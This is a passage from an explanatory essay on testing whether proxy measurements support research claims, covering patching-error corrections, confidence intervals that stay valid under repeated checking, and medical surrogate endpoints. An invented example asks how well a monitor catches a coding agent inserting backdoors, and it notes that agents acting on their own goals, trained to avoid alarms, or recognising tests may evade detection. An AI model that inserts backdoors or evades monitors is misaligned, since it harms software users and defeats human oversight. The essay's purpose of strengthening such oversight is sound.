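For a single prompt, the method first sorts the components by estimated effect into eight groups and patches a few from each group exactly. It then adds the median error of this sample to every estimate it will not check. It uses the rest of the budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

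The sample must represent the components being corrected. Suppose five unchecked estimates are too low by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Adding the median, 0.02, to each estimate reduces their total error from 0.12 to 0.04. If researchers had instead measured only the largest components and found a typical error of 0.5, adding that would raise the total to 2.38. Zhang and colleagues tested a correction based on only the largest components. It made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

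The researchers also corrected average effects over many prompts by adding each component's average error on a few calibration prompts. On factual questions, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in two models. On the names task, it raised the error by 52% in one of them. The calibration measurements favoured prompts on which a component's estimated effect was large, so the measured errors were probably unrepresentative. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error. If the true error is 0.10, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15.

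Calibration also inherits the limits of the exact measurement, which in this case includes interactions with the rest of the network.

### Certifying the estimate

A proxy's average over a sample may differ from its average over all the cases a claim covers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that researchers chose the sample size in advance. If they instead check the result repeatedly and stop when it looks good, the interval will miss the true average more than 5% of the time.

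*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. The method applies to experiments that intervene on a network, such as patching and interchange interventions. Researchers must first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers and define a score between 0 and 1. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. With 1,000 trials, this widens the margin of error from ±0.043 to ±0.095.

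A more efficient version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be as low as 0.9, suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets before each trial that the score will be above 0.9. If the average is 0.9, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is evidence against 0.9. With the largest bets the method allows, each perfect score multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 perfect scores in a row are enough. In Asiaee's experiments, the fastest certification of a 0.9 average took 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the simpler version.

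The guarantee applies only to the chosen interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified image classifier that kept 256 of the original's 512 neurons in one layer, and measured how often the two classifiers agreed after neuron values were swapped between inputs. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, they agreed 99% of the time, and the method certified agreement of at least 95%. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time.

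The guarantee also does not cover the choice of score. On the names task in GPT-2 small, restoring three name-copying heads was enough to certify a recovery of at least 90% after 110 trials, although the circuit found by hand has 26 heads. Three are enough because their clean values already contain the result of the earlier steps, so the certificate does not show that the explanation is complete.

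The score also counts any recovery below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. If a patch fully restored the answer on 90% of prompts but had a recovery of −400% on the other 10%, the true average would be 50%, and the method would certify a value close to 90%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method cannot establish whether a metric captures the right mechanism or whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

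### A procedure and an invented example

These checks fit into a short procedure:

1. Name the target, including the people, inputs and conditions it covers.
2. List every substitution between the target and the reported number.
3. For each substitution, state whether it is likely to make the number too high or too low, or that the direction is unknown.
4. For each substitution, say in advance what result would refute the link, then look for that result.

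The first step can change the conclusion by itself. In an illustrative test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave teenagers inadequate answers in 12.5% of conversations about injuries from suicide attempts. But the estimated total burden was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing a product and a health ministry setting priorities would need different targets.

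Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of its coding agent's attempts to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. Researchers told the agent to put backdoors into small programs. A judge model confirmed 200 of them, and the monitor caught 196. The target is the share of attempts the monitor would catch if the agent made them on its own in the company's real code.

| Substitution | Likely error | Result that would refute the link |
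|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts for all attempts of this kind | Either direction | A lower confidence limit below 95% |
| The judge's verdict for a real backdoor | Too high if the judge and the monitor miss the same ones | Engineers find enough missed backdoors among the rejected cases |
| Small programs for the company's code | Probably too high | Detection falls below 95% when researchers plant the same backdoors in real code |
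| Backdoors on request for the agent's own attempts | Unknown, probably too high | The monitor misses more when the agent has a goal and chooses its own method |
| Today's agent for later versions | Too high if training rewards avoiding alarms | Detection falls in a new test after training |

The first substitution passes, since 196 out of 200 supports a detection rate of at least 95.5% with 95% confidence. That is only half a percentage point above the 95% the company wants to claim, so even small errors in the other substitutions could make the claim false. If engineers found ten real backdoors that both the judge and the monitor had missed, the rate would fall to 196 out of 210, or 93%. Until someone runs the other tests, the company can claim only that the monitor catches at least 95% of backdoors that the agent writes on request in small programs and that the judge recognises. If nobody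 can think of a result that would refute a link, that link is an assumption, and the claim should state it.

### From easy cases to hard ones

One could object that researchers can run these tests only where they already know the right answer, as with small networks, short programs and questions that people can check. They need proxies most for large models and tasks that nobody can check, and a proxy that passes the tests on easier cases may not work there.

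Examples from medicine give this objection some support. By 1996, trials had shown that lowering blood pressure with low-dose diuretics saved lives, but Fleming and DeMets warned that blood pressure could be a misleading surrogate for newer drugs with other effects on the body. People can also apply evidence against a treatment too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions.

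Researchers can test part of the objection by ordering cases by difficulty. They validate the proxy on the easiest cases, predict its error on harder ones whose answers they also know, and see how quickly the predictions fail as difficulty increases. Researchers have tested forecasts of rare language model failures in this way, using much larger sets of queries than the forecasts were based on. If the error stays steady as cases get harder, researchers have reason to extrapolate a little further, but the method cannot detect a change that begins beyond the last case with a known answer, such as a model becoming able to recognise a test.

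Another response is to rely on the proxy provisionally and keep measuring the target. The Food and Drug Administration approved the heart failure drug flosequinan because it helped patients exercise, on condition that a trial also measured deaths. The trial found that the drug raised mortality by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) recommends wider use of such conditional approvals. This approach works only if people can observe failures and still reverse the decision. They might be unable to do either if the monitor missed a backdoor.
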